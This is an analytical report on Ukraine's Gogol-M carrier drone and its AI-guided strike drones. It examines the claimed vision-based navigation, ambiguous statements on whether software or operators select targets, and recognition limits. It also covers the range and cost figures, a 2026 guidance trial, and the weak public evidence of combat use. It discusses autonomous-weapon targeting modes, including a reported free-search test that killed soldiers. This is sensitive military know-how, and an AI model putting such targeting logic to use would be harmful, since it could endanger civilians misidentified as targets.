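# Ukraine's Gogol-M carrier drone and its AI-guided strike drones

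## What was announced in May 2025 and how the drone is said to fly

Gogol-M is a Ukrainian carrier drone, an unmanned aeroplane that carries two small attack drones most of the way to a distant target, then releases them. Strategy Force Solutions, a private Ukrainian company, makes it. In late May 2025, the company and the Ukrainian government announced that Gogol-M had flown its first combat missions. They said the two small drones could find and hit targets up to 300 km away, using artificial intelligence (AI) instead of a pilot. Almost everything publicly known about the aircraft comes from a few statements made that month, which do not agree on every point.

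The earliest announcement was a video that Strategy Force Solution posted on 5 May. Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops ‘mother ship UAV' with 300 km range*, reproduced a still from it. On 26 May Forbes published an interview with the company's chief technology officer, who gave his name only as Andrii and said that the first autonomous missions against Russian targets had taken place. Litnarovych and Frolova's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* quoted his comparison with conventional weapons: "A $10,000 mission replaces what previously required $3–$5 million missile systems." According to Espreso's *Ukrainian military debuts AI-powered GOGOL-M drones against Russian targets* (2025), he also said that the company could not yet share verifiable footage of an attack.

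Official confirmation came on 29 May, when Mykhailo Fedorov, then Deputy Prime Minister for Innovation and Minister of Digital Transformation, posted a video and a short text on Telegram. *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time*, from the state news agency Ukrinform, summarised the post. Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, issued an announcement with much the same figures, which Militarnyi's *Attacking Enemy With FPV Drones* summarised. On 30 May a company representative answered questions from Janes, and these answers were in places the most informative of the accounts. The representative said that operators define the target before launch, which is hard to reconcile with what Fedorov had written a day earlier.

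Andrii, of Strategy Force Solutions (StratForce), told Forbes that he had developed drones to inspect infrastructure, photograph faults and report their position, and that he turned the project to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. He said the company could produce 50 carriers and 400 strike drones a month if it received military contracts. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's $10K drone motherships with laser vision replace $5M missiles* omitted that condition, stating that the company "now builds" those numbers.

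Several outlets also named the wrong maker. Fratsyvir's *Ukraine’s AI-powered ‘mother drone’ sees first combat use, minister says* and Ukrinform both said that Brave1 had developed the system. The mistake probably began with the minister. In the version of his statement printed in LB.ua's *Digital minister says Ukraine uses AI-powered mothership drone for first time* (2025), Fedorov said that Brave1 "has created" the new AI solution. Brave1 is not a manufacturer but a platform that links defence companies, the armed forces and investors. Censor.NET's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered mother drone for first time* reported that the platform listed more than 3,600 products from over 1,500 developers at the time. Brave1's own announcement, as Militarnyi reported it, credited the drones to Strategy Force Solutions.

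Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 and lost the post that July, as WNYC's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* reported. By September he had announced his own defence-technology company, with Alex Karp, the head of the American data firm Palantir, as its first major investor, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*.

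### Why one drone carries another

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot normally steers through its onboard camera. Its small battery limits how far it can fly, and its radio link fails when a hill or building blocks the signal. Jamming, which is radio interference that cuts this link or blocks satellite positioning, can stop it even sooner. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Army Technology put the range of such drones at only about 10–20 km.

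A carrier lets a small drone hit distant targets, since the small drone starts its own flight close to the target with a full battery. The added range matters because Russian forces had moved valuable equipment far back to escape drones and artillery, as Army Recognition's *Ukraine integrates carrier drones and long-range UAVs to intensify deep strikes* noted in the spring of 2025.

Ukraine had carrier drones before Gogol-M. In his April article *Flying Aircraft Carriers*, Hambling (2025) dated the first Russian reports of them to November 2023. He also cited the Russian news agency TASS, which in March 2025 described FPV attacks 25 miles (40 km) or more behind the lines in seven regions. The carriers Ukraine had shown by then included winged and multi-rotor aircraft that carried one, two, four or six FPV drones. Euromaidan Press reproduced a March 2025 post about a six-drone model that,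 according to Fedorov, also served as a radio repeater. Ukraine had also launched FPV drones from unmanned boats. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem* listed strikes on an oil platform in the Black Sea in December 2024 and on two air-defence vehicles in occupied Crimea four months later.

In the operations that Hambling described, people still flew the small drones. The carrier stayed in the area and relayed signals between each FPV drone and its pilot. A commander in Ukraine's National Guard with the callsign Michael told him that this took a lot of coordination because, with analogue video, every drone needs its own frequency. Michael next wanted a lock-on function, so that the carrier could stay away from the jammers while the small drones flew in and held on to their targets. He called it a work in progress. Seven weeks later, Andrii claimed much more than lock-on. The two men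 spoke for different organisations, so their accounts don't conflict, but Andrii's company was claiming to be well ahead of one experienced unit. Four days after Fedorov's post, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published a survey of Russian and Ukrainian AI drones with a more sceptical title, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

### What "autonomous" can mean

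The announcements use "autonomous" for at least five different jobs. A drone may navigate to a place on its own, detect an object in the camera's view, and recognise that object as, say, a parked bomber. It may also select the target, which means deciding to attack that particular object, and carry out the attack itself, including steering and detonation.

Software can take over some of these jobs and leave the others to people. Suppose an operator loads a photograph of a particular fuel tank, and the drone flies 300 km, finds the tank that matches and dives at it. The operator selected the target, and the software did the navigation, detection, recognition and attack. If the operator instead orders the drone to patrol a road and hit any air-defence vehicle that appears, the software also selects the target. Software does less in terminal guidance, where the pilot picks a target on the screen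 and the software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI had greatly improved single functions of Ukrainian systems, such as target recognition, tracking and navigation, but that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets from start to finish on their own.

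The best-known definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on how it selects and attacks targets. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC adds that because such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile, the user cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

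The US Defense Department used almost the same wording in its 2012 Directive 3000.09. The directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists that November, covered any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator." The department replaced that text with a new edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no definition is generally accepted internationally. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for routinely conflating the narrower terms.

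Under either definition, flying without GPS or recognising a target that someone has already chosen does not make Gogol-M an autonomous weapon. Much of what the company advertised consists of these two abilities.

### From the catapult to the release

Based on the published video, Army Technology described a fixed-wing aircraft that carries one small drone on a pylon under each wing and appears to take off from a catapult. The company told Janes that the crew sets the route, the altitude, images of the target and the method of attack before launch.

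From there the onboard software, SmartPilot, flies the aircraft. Fedorov described its method as visual-inertial navigation, which uses camera images and motion sensors instead of satellite signals to work out position. The motion sensors measure acceleration and turns, and the software adds these up to estimate how far the aircraft has gone and in which direction. It makes a second estimate from how the ground moves across the camera images. Both estimates drift because each small error carries over into the next step. A hypothetical error of one per cent of the distance flown would leave an aircraft 3 km off course after 300 km, too far to find a parked aeroplane.

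The answers to Janes indicate that SmartPilot corrects the drift by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite imagery, so that a recognisable river bend or road junction can reset the estimate. The representative also said that navigation relies on route predictions and "base stations", but Janes did not report what these stations do or how far they reach. If they are radio transmitters on the ground, as the term usually means, then navigation "without GPS" would still use an outside signal, which would help less as distance increased.

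The accounts differ on the role of LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Espreso, Militarnyi and dev.ua's *Ukraine first used an AI-powered drone to strike Russian targets*, all drawing on the Forbes interview, reported that LIDAR builds a three-dimensional map of the surroundings and works in any light and weather. Rozouvan reported for Janes that the laser serves only as a rangefinder, measuring the distance to whatever it points at. According to her article, SmartPilot makes a 3D map from positional data, satellite imagery and predictive modelling.

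The rangefinder version is more believable. In all three retellings of the interview, the sentence about laser mapping is outside the quotation marks. Andrii is quoted as saying only that cameras, LIDAR and communication together let the AI navigate and avoid obstacles. Fedorov also wrote that the system finds its way by camera and that LIDAR only adds accuracy. A mapping laser has to scan a whole scene, which adds weight and uses power on an aircraft whose designer stressed lightness. Fog and cloud scatter laser light, so "any weather" is doubtful for either version. Without a mapping laser, SmartPilot depends on what its cameras can see, and darkness, low cloud or fresh snow would make it harder to match that view with a satellite picture.

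The carrier releases its two FPV drones near the target area, each with a lighter version of SmartPilot. The company told Janes that they can fly another 10–20 km. Andrii said that they then look for their targets, including moving ones, or land and wait in ambush beside an airfield or a convoy route. The carrier flies home if it is close enough to return. In the older practice, the carrier stayed overhead to relay the pilot's signals, so if it leaves, the strike drones must be able to operate without that relay.

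Nobody has published how high Gogol-M flies or how often it survives the trip. Michael, speaking of carriers in general, told Hambling that winged models fly above small-arms fire and many other drones but are easier to detect by radar. He said crews have to plan routes through gaps in Russian air defences.

### Range and cost

The published figures come from different people on different days:

| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
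|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 20 feet (about 6 m) | Forbes interview, in Espreso |
| Payload | up to 9 kg | Company to Janes, in Rozouvan |
| Time in the air | 10 hours | Company to Janes, in Rozouvan |
| Distance flown before release | up to 300 km | Fedorov, in LB.ua; company to Janes, in Rozouvan |
| Greatest distance from which the carrier returns | 100 km | Fedorov, in LB.ua; Brave1, in Militarnyi |
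| Further flight of the strike drones | 10–20 km | Company to Janes, in Rozouvan |
| Cost of one mission | about $10,000 | Andrii, in Litnarovych and Frolova; Fedorov, in LB.ua |

Some press reports misstated these figures. Fratsyvir and Ukrinform described 300 km as a distance behind enemy lines, but the company told Janes that it is how far the carrier travels before releasing its strike drones. Any distance between the launch site and the front line therefore counts toward the 300 km. Army Technology combined the 100 km and 300 km figures, so that the carrier seems to turn back at 100 km on a 300 km mission. Summaries of the Forbes interview say the carrier flies home without mentioning a limit, though Fedorov and Brave1 both gave one.

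The range figures also fit poorly with the stated endurance. An aircraft that needed all 10 hours to cover 300 km would be flying at only 30 km/h, and a stiff headwind could stop its forward progress. Gogol-M's cruising speed is unpublished, but another Ukrainian carrier, the Gara Neith, cruises at 80 km/h, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine has created a Gara Neith UAV that can "lift" FPV drones*. At that speed, Gogol-M would cover 300 km in 3.75 hours and could complete the return trip in 7.5 hours, well within its stated endurance. The longest return trip under Fedorov's figures, 100 km each way, would take 2.5 hours.

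Endurance alone, then, cannot explain why the carrier's range is limited to 300 km, or why it can return only from 100 km. Perhaps the 10 hours apply to an aircraft without its two strike drones, whose weight and drag would shorten the flight. The limits may also come from navigation or radio contact. The Gara Neith has a similar gap. It can fly up to 180 km in total, but its makers give a control radius of 75 km and a delivery distance of 50 km. Or the planners may not expect a carrier to survive a long return flight through air defences. The company has not explained the limits, and each of these explanations would mean something different for how independent the aircraft is.

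Fedorov wrote that a missile launch costs 300 to 500 times as much as a Gogol-M mission. That is Andrii's $3–5 million divided by $10,000, so the minister's ratio adds no evidence for the company's price comparison.

The comparison with a missile also leaves out the payload. Gogol-M carries 9 kg, which must cover both strike drones, so each averages 4.5 kg including airframe, battery and explosive. Ukraine's own reusable long-range drones carry 250 kg bombs, nearly 28 times Gogol-M's entire load, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s new long-range drones capable of round-trip bombing missions*. A few kilograms can wreck a parked aircraft or a radar, so the comparison is reasonable for those targets, but it means little for a bridge or a hardened shelter. Litnarovych and Frolova quoted one of the soldiers who tried the system, who wished for a bigger warhead.

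Brave1 gave $10,000 as the cost of a flight that releases two strike drones, without saying whether that covers a lost carrier. A mission costs roughly the price of the two strike drones plus the carrier's price multiplied by the chance of losing it. On short trips that chance may be small, and $10,000 is plausible. Beyond 100 km, by Fedorov's account, the carrier does not come back, so the cost includes a whole aircraft with a 6 m wingspan, its cameras, its laser and its computer. The only price available for a comparable machine is more than 19 million hryvnias (around $450,000 at mid-2025 rates) for the Gara Neith complex, which was on sale through Brave1's marketplace, though a "complex" may include several aircraft and ground equipment.

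The mission could cost much more than claimed and still be cheap compared with a missile. If a lost carrier added $100,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the mission would still cost between 1/45 and 1/27 as much as the missile Andrii cited. But what matters to a commander is the cost per target destroyed, which depends on how many of the small drones hit a target. Neither the company nor the ministry has published that number.

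## Who chooses the target, the software or the operator

A strike drone's task after the carrier releases it depends on whether someone has already chosen its target. Fedorov, the minister, wrote on 29 May 2025 that the AI "independently identifies and selects targets", in the translation Fratsyvir published. The company's representative told Janes on 30 May that operators define the target before launch and preset its images, the route, the altitude and the method of attack, as Rozouvan reported. Taken at face value, the two statements cannot both be true of the same mission.

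Translation accounts for some of the gap. RBC-Ukraine translated Fedorov's sentence in the singular, with the AI recognising and selecting "the target" on its own. Software that picks one preset bomber out of a camera image does, in a sense, select the target, even though a person chose it hours earlier. In Militarnyi's summary, Brave1 credited the drones with "target acquisition", a military term for finding and fixing on a target, whoever chose it. Ukrainian usage is also loose. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, and that its military used "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably.

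The representative's answer deserves more weight than the minister's post because it is more specific, and because a company that sells autonomy gains little by understating it, except perhaps with buyers who worry about machines that choose their own targets. But the company was not consistent either. The same representative claimed "autonomous targeting" and said that SmartPilot "makes real-time decisions similar to a human pilot", including identifying the target with two cameras. These claims are compatible with a preset target, since a drone given a photograph of a radar still has to identify the radar when it arrives.

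Litnarovych and Frolova quoted Andrii as telling Forbes that the system could attack "without constant operator control". Euromaidan Press, retelling the same interview, wrote "without human control", which is a much stronger claim. dev.ua also quoted the company's website on drones that "independently identify targets" without direct human control, but that line describes MAFKA, a separate product.

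Outlets differ on whether one of the soldiers who tried Gogol-M said he chose the targets. Litnarovych and Frolova quote him as saying, "I just set the waypoints, choose the targets, and watch it work," and dev.ua also has him selecting targets. Euromaidan Press quotes only, "I set the waypoints and watch it work." The longer quotation is probably right, because two outlets carried it in slightly different words, and one editor is more likely to have cut the phrase than two are to have invented it.

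Even the longer quotation does not make clear what the soldier chose. He may have loaded a photograph of one particular aircraft, or picked "aircraft" from a list. A second soldier said the flight was fascinating to watch from the coordination centre, so some information must have reached the ground during at least one trial. If that included live pictures, a person might have been able to call off an attack, but neither the company nor the ministry has claimed this.

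### One object, a class of objects, or anything at all

Suppose a reconnaissance photograph shows a Russian bomber parked at an airfield that civilian planes also use, and a crew launches Gogol-M against it. While the carrier is on its way, the bomber taxis to another stand and a civilian cargo plane takes its place. The strike drone's action on arrival depends on the instructions the crew gave it.

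The crew may have programmed the drone to attack only the bomber in the photograph. The software compares its camera images with the stored ones. It should find no match on the old stand and hold off, so if the drone hits the cargo plane anyway, the software has misidentified the plane. On this reading, a person selected the target, so Gogol-M falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

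A photograph alone doesn't identify an individual aircraft, because two bombers of the same model look alike from a few hundred metres. Only the location ties the picture to one of them. The same software could search a single stand for one particular bomber, or the whole airfield for anything that resembles the picture. In the second case, it may attack a bomber that no one in the crew has ever seen. Strategy Force Solutions has not published how large an area the software searches.

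The crew may instead have preset a class of target, such as "bombers at this airfield". The drone could then find a bomber that had moved to a new stand, which is the main military reason to preset a class. If three bombers are parked there, the software selects which one to hit. A cargo plane is safe only if the software can tell it from a bomber. A person has chosen the class, the place and roughly the time, but not the specific object, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

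At least one Ukrainian company was working towards letting software choose the target. CSIS described ZIR, an add-on kit of camera, computer and software, whose makers said it could carry out uploaded missions to find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. The objects its software recognises include tanks, artillery, civilian cars and minivans. CSIS did not explain whether operators use the car and minivan categories to avoid such vehicles or to attack them.

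In a free search, the crew sets only an area, and the drone may strike a cargo plane as readily as a bomber. Ukraine may have tried this in 2024. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), New Scientist reported in June 2026 that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry had described a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Tom's Hardware identified the source as drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the ten quadcopters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Drones with human pilots later inspected the area, and the quadcopters were judged to have killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed one truck.

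That account comes from one man, two years after the event, and does not concern Gogol-M. It also provides little evidence of whether Ukrainian software could handle a preset target class in 2025. Free search is the least demanding mode for the software, because a drone that may attack anything does not have to distinguish a bomber from a cargo plane.

For Gogol-M, free search has the weakest support of the three. It rests on a literal reading of one sentence by Fedorov, but his own post named aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure as kinds of target. The crew would also have no reason to load images of a target if the drones were free to hit anything. It is harder to tell whether the drones look for one object or for a class, and the answer may vary by mission. A photograph and a location are enough to find a fuel depot, which does not move, but a mobile missile launcher may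 have driven away before the drone arrives.

### The comparison with a cruise missile

If Gogol-M attacks one preset object, a sceptic could fairly argue that it is a slow, cheap cruise missile that splits in two at the end, and that calling it autonomous adds nothing to the argument over who chooses the target. For decades, some cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures on the way to a target that a person chose before launch. CSIS reported that Ukraine's long-range attack drones similarly compare the view below with preloaded satellite and terrain data, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan that set out the mission minute by minute.

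The comparison is sound for the choice of target but weaker on timing. A cruise missile flying at 850 km/h covers 300 km in about 21 minutes. Gogol-M would need nearly four hours at the Gara Neith's cruising speed. This gives the bomber much longer to leave its stand, and the crew's last look at it is far out of date when the strike drone arrives.

In ordinary terminal guidance this gap is seconds or minutes. According to CSIS, a pilot using VGI-9, a common Ukrainian targeting system, flies to the area, searches the live video, confirms the target by eye and only then switches on the lock. A pilot who saw a cargo plane on the bomber's stand could leave the lock off. The company has not described any such check for Gogol-M once the carrier is in the air.

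The cruise-missile comparison also does not cover what the company calls ambush mode. According to Litnarovych and Frolova, the strike drones can land and wait for a convoy or aircraft returning to base, then attack by themselves. Euromaidan Press wrote that they can stay hidden for hours. Rozouvan's article partly supports this, since the representative listed "loitering or precision landing modes" among SmartPilot's functions.

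A crew planning an ambush can't load a photograph of a convoy that hasn't arrived. It might know what one of the vehicles looks like, but not the order in which they will come or what else will use the road. So either a person watches through the drone's camera and gives the order, or the software waits for something that fits a description. Drone ambushes were already a widely used tactic, according to dev.ua. When a pilot is watching the video, the pilot chooses the target. But a Gogol-M strike drone may be 300 km from its crew, and the carrier that might have relayed its signals may have left. If the ambush works without an operator, as the company claims, the software picks a target that fits a preset class.

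Suppose the drone is sitting in the grass beside the runway, waiting for the bomber to return, and a cargo plane lands first. Its camera would show the plane from the side and below, so the satellite image that guided the drone to the airfield, taken from above, would be little help in telling the two aircraft apart. The drone would need other pictures, or software trained to recognise the type of aircraft from any angle.

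All these accounts describe ambush as a capability, and none describes an ambush that a Gogol-M drone carried out. The drones were therefore probably sent to strike a preset object in the missions announced in May 2025, while the company was probably offering to sell drones that could pick a target from a preset class.

### How well onboard recognition works

The evidence below is about other drones in the same war, not Gogol-M. For many of them, the task was easier because a pilot had already found the target.

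CSIS gave the most favourable figures. From interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, it reported that the distance at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. It also reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This success rate shows how well a drone reaches a target that a pilot has confirmed, but it is weak evidence of whether the drone could have found the target alone. One company in the study, The Fourth Law, already had terminal guidance in serial production but was still testing software that would find targets without a pilot.

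A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said the technology was still "raw" in May 2025 and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The Institute for the Study of War, which reported his remarks, judged a few days after Fedorov's post that the effectiveness and autonomy of carrier drones, including the Gogol-M, were unclear because the drones were still in battlefield testing.

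Camera resolution may explain part of the disagreement. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack", an AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, said that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. At 500 metres, a hypothetical camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide would cover a strip 1,000 metres across, so an 8-metre truck would take up about 5 pixels and a 40-metre bomber about 26. At 1 km, they would take up about 3 and 13. A parked bomber is therefore a much easier target than a truck in a convoy. Better cameras would help, but Jack also said that high-quality sensors are expensive, and they would be lost with each strike because Gogol-M's strike drones do not come back.

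An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that good pilots could spot, even though the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. "Our training models are not good right now," he said. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that after Operation Spider's Web, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, which might keep a drone from matching the aircraft with the clean image in its memory.

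In its summary, CSIS credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, but its chapter on target recognition lists both among the main obstacles, along with fog, rain, snow and darkness. The Institute for the Study of War cited footage published in January 2024 of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last minute.

Repainting the bomber also puts the cargo plane at greater risk. Recognition software typically scores how well each object matches a target, and the developers set the score at which the drone may attack. If they set it high, the drone will miss bombers disguised with fresh paint and tyres on their wings, but lowering it to catch more of them also means attacking more aircraft that aren't bombers. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said that its software identified Russian targets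 with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure is a score of this kind, which he demonstrated with pictures on a computer, not a measure of how often the software was right in combat.

Officers and developers mostly complain about targets the software missed. A miss wastes a drone, but a false match could kill the crew of the cargo plane, and none of these sources includes a rate for false matches.

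The interviewees disagreed about how close Ukraine was to drones that could navigate, detect, select and strike targets without a pilot. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that such weapons did not exist yet. But one of the people it quoted, a National Guard drone developer called "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. Jack took a middle position, that the hard part was making such systems reliable in large numbers. His view is consistent with an isolated trial like the one Kokhanovskyy described.

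### The tests of September 2026

The most systematic evidence comes from a trial of automatic guidance against moving vehicles, which the defence ministry and Brave1 reported in September 2026. It was the first large-scale trial to use the same scenario for every company. Seven companies took part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

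If the manufacturer quoted in May 2025 was right that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, this is clear progress in 16 months, although the test drones were fairly large, with a payload of at least 2 kg. But with only three attempts, a system that hits its target half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance. If all seven systems were equally good, a hit rate of about 76 per cent would best fit the six passes out of seven. The ministry did not publish the number of hits.

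It is also unclear how much of the choosing the software did. The ministry wrote that the drone had to detect and acquire the vehicle, which suggests that the software found it. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) likewise reported that the drone had to acquire the target independently, and that the pilot let go of the controller at that moment. Until then, the pilot was presumably flying and could point the camera at the vehicle. Neither account mentions a second vehicle, a decoy or anything else the drone was supposed to leave alone. With only one vehicle to find, the organisers had in effect chosen the target when they put it on the range. The trial shows that most of these systems can find and hit a moving vehicle, but not whether they would avoid hitting the wrong one.

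Neither account names Gogol-M or its maker, and the conditions were very different from a Gogol-M mission. The drones flew 2 km with a pilot at the controls for part of the way. Gogol-M's drones start their attack up to 300 km from the launch site, after hours in which the target may have moved.

According to the ministry's English text, a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike, but in LB.ua's translation of the ministry's statement, a human makes the decision to employ AI. A crew that sends drones to wait beside a road for any convoy would meet LB.ua's wording, because a person decided to use the software. The crew would fall short of the ministry's English wording only if "a strike" means an attack on a particular target rather than the mission as a whole.

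## What evidence there is that it was used in combat

People who argue over who chose the targets assume that Gogol-M attacked some. The public evidence for this consists of statements by the company and the government, and videos that, according to published descriptions, show the aircraft but no attack.

### The videos and the statements

The fullest description of the footage, in Army Technology, mentions the carrier, a drone under each wing and an apparent catapult, but no drone leaving its pylon and no hit. A reporter would be unlikely to omit either event. Fratsyvir's article nevertheless captioned the minister's video as showing the "first-ever use" of the carrier in combat, and Ukrinform called it a video of the drone in action. A catapult launch looks the same in a test as in a combat mission. The footage is good evidence that the aircraft exists and can carry two small drones, but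 weak evidence of what it did after take-off.

Andrii admitted that he could not yet share verifiable footage of an attack, but this is only weak evidence against combat use, because such footage would be hard to get. An FPV drone normally sends its video to the pilot by radio, so the ground station keeps a recording even though the drone blows up. If a drone attacks 300 km away without a radio link, its recording is destroyed with it. Pictures of the hit would then have to come from a satellite, a reconnaissance drone or the carrier itself, if it stayed to film and returned. Live video from the strike drone would be the best proof of a hit, but it would also raise doubts about how independent the drone was. The drone would have needed a working link to send the video, and a person might have been able to use that link to intervene.

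Fedorov's post was vaguer than Andrii's claim of completed missions and the headlines it produced. In the text that Censor.NET published, Fedorov wrote that "artificial intelligence-based drones are already operating" on the battlefield, which could mean AI drones in general, and he described the carrier in terms of what it can do. The Institute for the Study of War took the post to mean that the carrier had gone through battlefield tests. Brave1 made the strongest official claim. According to Militarnyi, it reported that the FPV drones had found and engaged targets autonomously, but it did not say what the targets were or whether the drones destroyed them.

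None of the accounts gives a date, a place, a military unit or a specific target. Litnarovych and Frolova's article comes closest, with "Russian military positions". Nearly every report mentions airfields, missile sites and oil depots, but as examples of what the drones could attack. It is also unclear who the crews were, since Army Technology wrote that Ukraine's armed forces had deployed the system, while Alexandrova (2025), in *Ukraine Deploys AI-Controlled ‘Mothership’ Drone for the First Time*, wrote that the company had. Army Technology also wrote that some details, including the strikes, were classified.

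The only users on record are two anonymous soldiers quoted in the Forbes interview. dev.ua reported that they had tested the system, and its wording suggests that Andrii passed on their remarks. Neither is quoted as saying he saw a target destroyed. One wanted a larger warhead, perhaps because a hit had disappointed him, or perhaps only because he knew how small the warhead was.

The missions were most likely a combat trial, meaning a few flights against real Russian positions. The Institute for the Study of War called them a "trial", and Litnarovych and Frolova called them a "test". The first part of such a mission is easy to believe, because Russian media had already reported carrier-launched attacks about 40 km behind the lines. Flying 300 km and then attacking without a pilot would have been a much larger step.

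### How two sources became many reports

More than a dozen outlets covered Gogol-M within about a week, but nearly all of the coverage goes back to the Forbes interview of 26 May and the posts by Fedorov and Brave1 on 29 May. The claim is therefore less well attested than the amount of coverage suggests. The Institute for the Study of War's survey, which has 54 footnotes, supports its account of Gogol-M with two links, one to the Forbes article and one to a Telegram post. Rozouvan also got new answers, but from the same company that had spoken to Forbes.

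The two original sources may not be independent. Fedorov's cost comparison matches Andrii's, so the ministry probably took at least some of its information from the company. The ministry may also have had reports from the military, which would make its post an independent confirmation, but it published none.

Several claims became stronger as outlets repeated them. UNN's *The effectiveness of strikes is increasing* quoted Fedorov's statement that the small drones "are able to" find and hit targets, but its headline said the carrier was "already destroying invaders". Army Technology wrote that the government had "confirmed" that the carrier transported its drones up to 100 km, as if describing an actual flight, but Fedorov had only given that distance as the limit for return trips. Espreso reported that Andrii called the system effective against oil storage, power grids and railways, and Alexandrova's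 article changed this to "proven effective".

Euromaidan Press also presented the claimed capacity of 50 carriers and 400 strike drones a month as current output, and wrote that Ukraine was "already in full-scale production". That capacity depended on defence ministry contracts, so the company probably wasn't yet producing at that rate.

Each carrier takes two strike drones, so 50 carriers would use only 100 strike drones if no carrier came back. Making 400 strike drones implies that each carrier flies four missions on average, or that the company expected to sell many strike drones separately. Fedorov said that carriers return only from missions of up to 100 km, so a plan based on reuse would involve mostly short flights, not the 300 km strikes in the headlines.

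Something similar had happened in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022) traced a story about the KUB-BLA, a small Russian attack drone, back to two press releases from its manufacturer, one of which didn't mention the drone. WIRED had warned that it was unclear whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine, but other outlets repeated the story without the warning.

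### Better evidence from the same summer

On 1 June 2025, three days after Fedorov's post, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spider's Web. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Ukraine had spent several months smuggling the drones into Russia. The security service's *SSU releases new video from special operation ‘Spider Web’* names four airfields and describes footage of one drone's flight from the roof of a modular house to a Tu-22M3 bomber at Belaya. That base is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Commercial satellite images taken over the following days showed wrecked bombers.

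According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Russia's defence ministry acknowledged the attack and damage to several aircraft but disputed the extent. Ukraine claimed that 41 were hit. Although the number of losses is disputed, there was evidence beyond Ukraine's word that drones had reached the bombers. For Gogol-M, there is no named airfield to check in satellite images and no Russian admission.

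The evidence for a Russian carrier drone is weaker, but still better than the evidence for Gogol-M. Ukrainian forces reported on 22 August 2025 that they had shot down an Orlan, a Russian reconnaissance drone, with two FPV drones on board. On 8 September, a source in Russia's defence industry told TASS that Russian forces were using Orlan-10s to carry attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War cited both statements. The two sides agree that Orlans have carried small drones, but neither statement shows that those drones hit anything.

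Defence Blog's *Russia claims it downed Ukrainian drone carrier* describes a video of an interceptor destroying what Russia says was a Ukrainian carrier drone over the occupied part of Kherson region. The article does not identify the model and dates the video's publication only to a "Sunday". It also says that the aircraft relayed signals to FPV drones, which was the normal job of Ukraine's earlier carriers. The video is therefore not evidence that Gogol-M was used in combat.

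Ukraine publishes footage of strikes when it sees an advantage in doing so, as it did with Spider's Web. But that attack itself exposed the smuggling method it depended on, so publicity gave away little more. The company hoped to sell Gogol-M for repeated use, and footage could have helped Russian analysts work out how the drones approached and how well their cameras could see. Even with only a date and a place, Russia would have known which of its losses to investigate. Andrii cited security as his reason for withholding his surname.

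The company and the government also had strong reasons to advertise the drone. The company needed orders. Fedorov's ministry had already hinted at a secret drone technology that would be a "new game changer", dev.ua reported, and Gogol-M may have been meant to fulfil that promise. An announcement could also push Russia to move air defences to bases far behind the front, whether or not the drone worked well.

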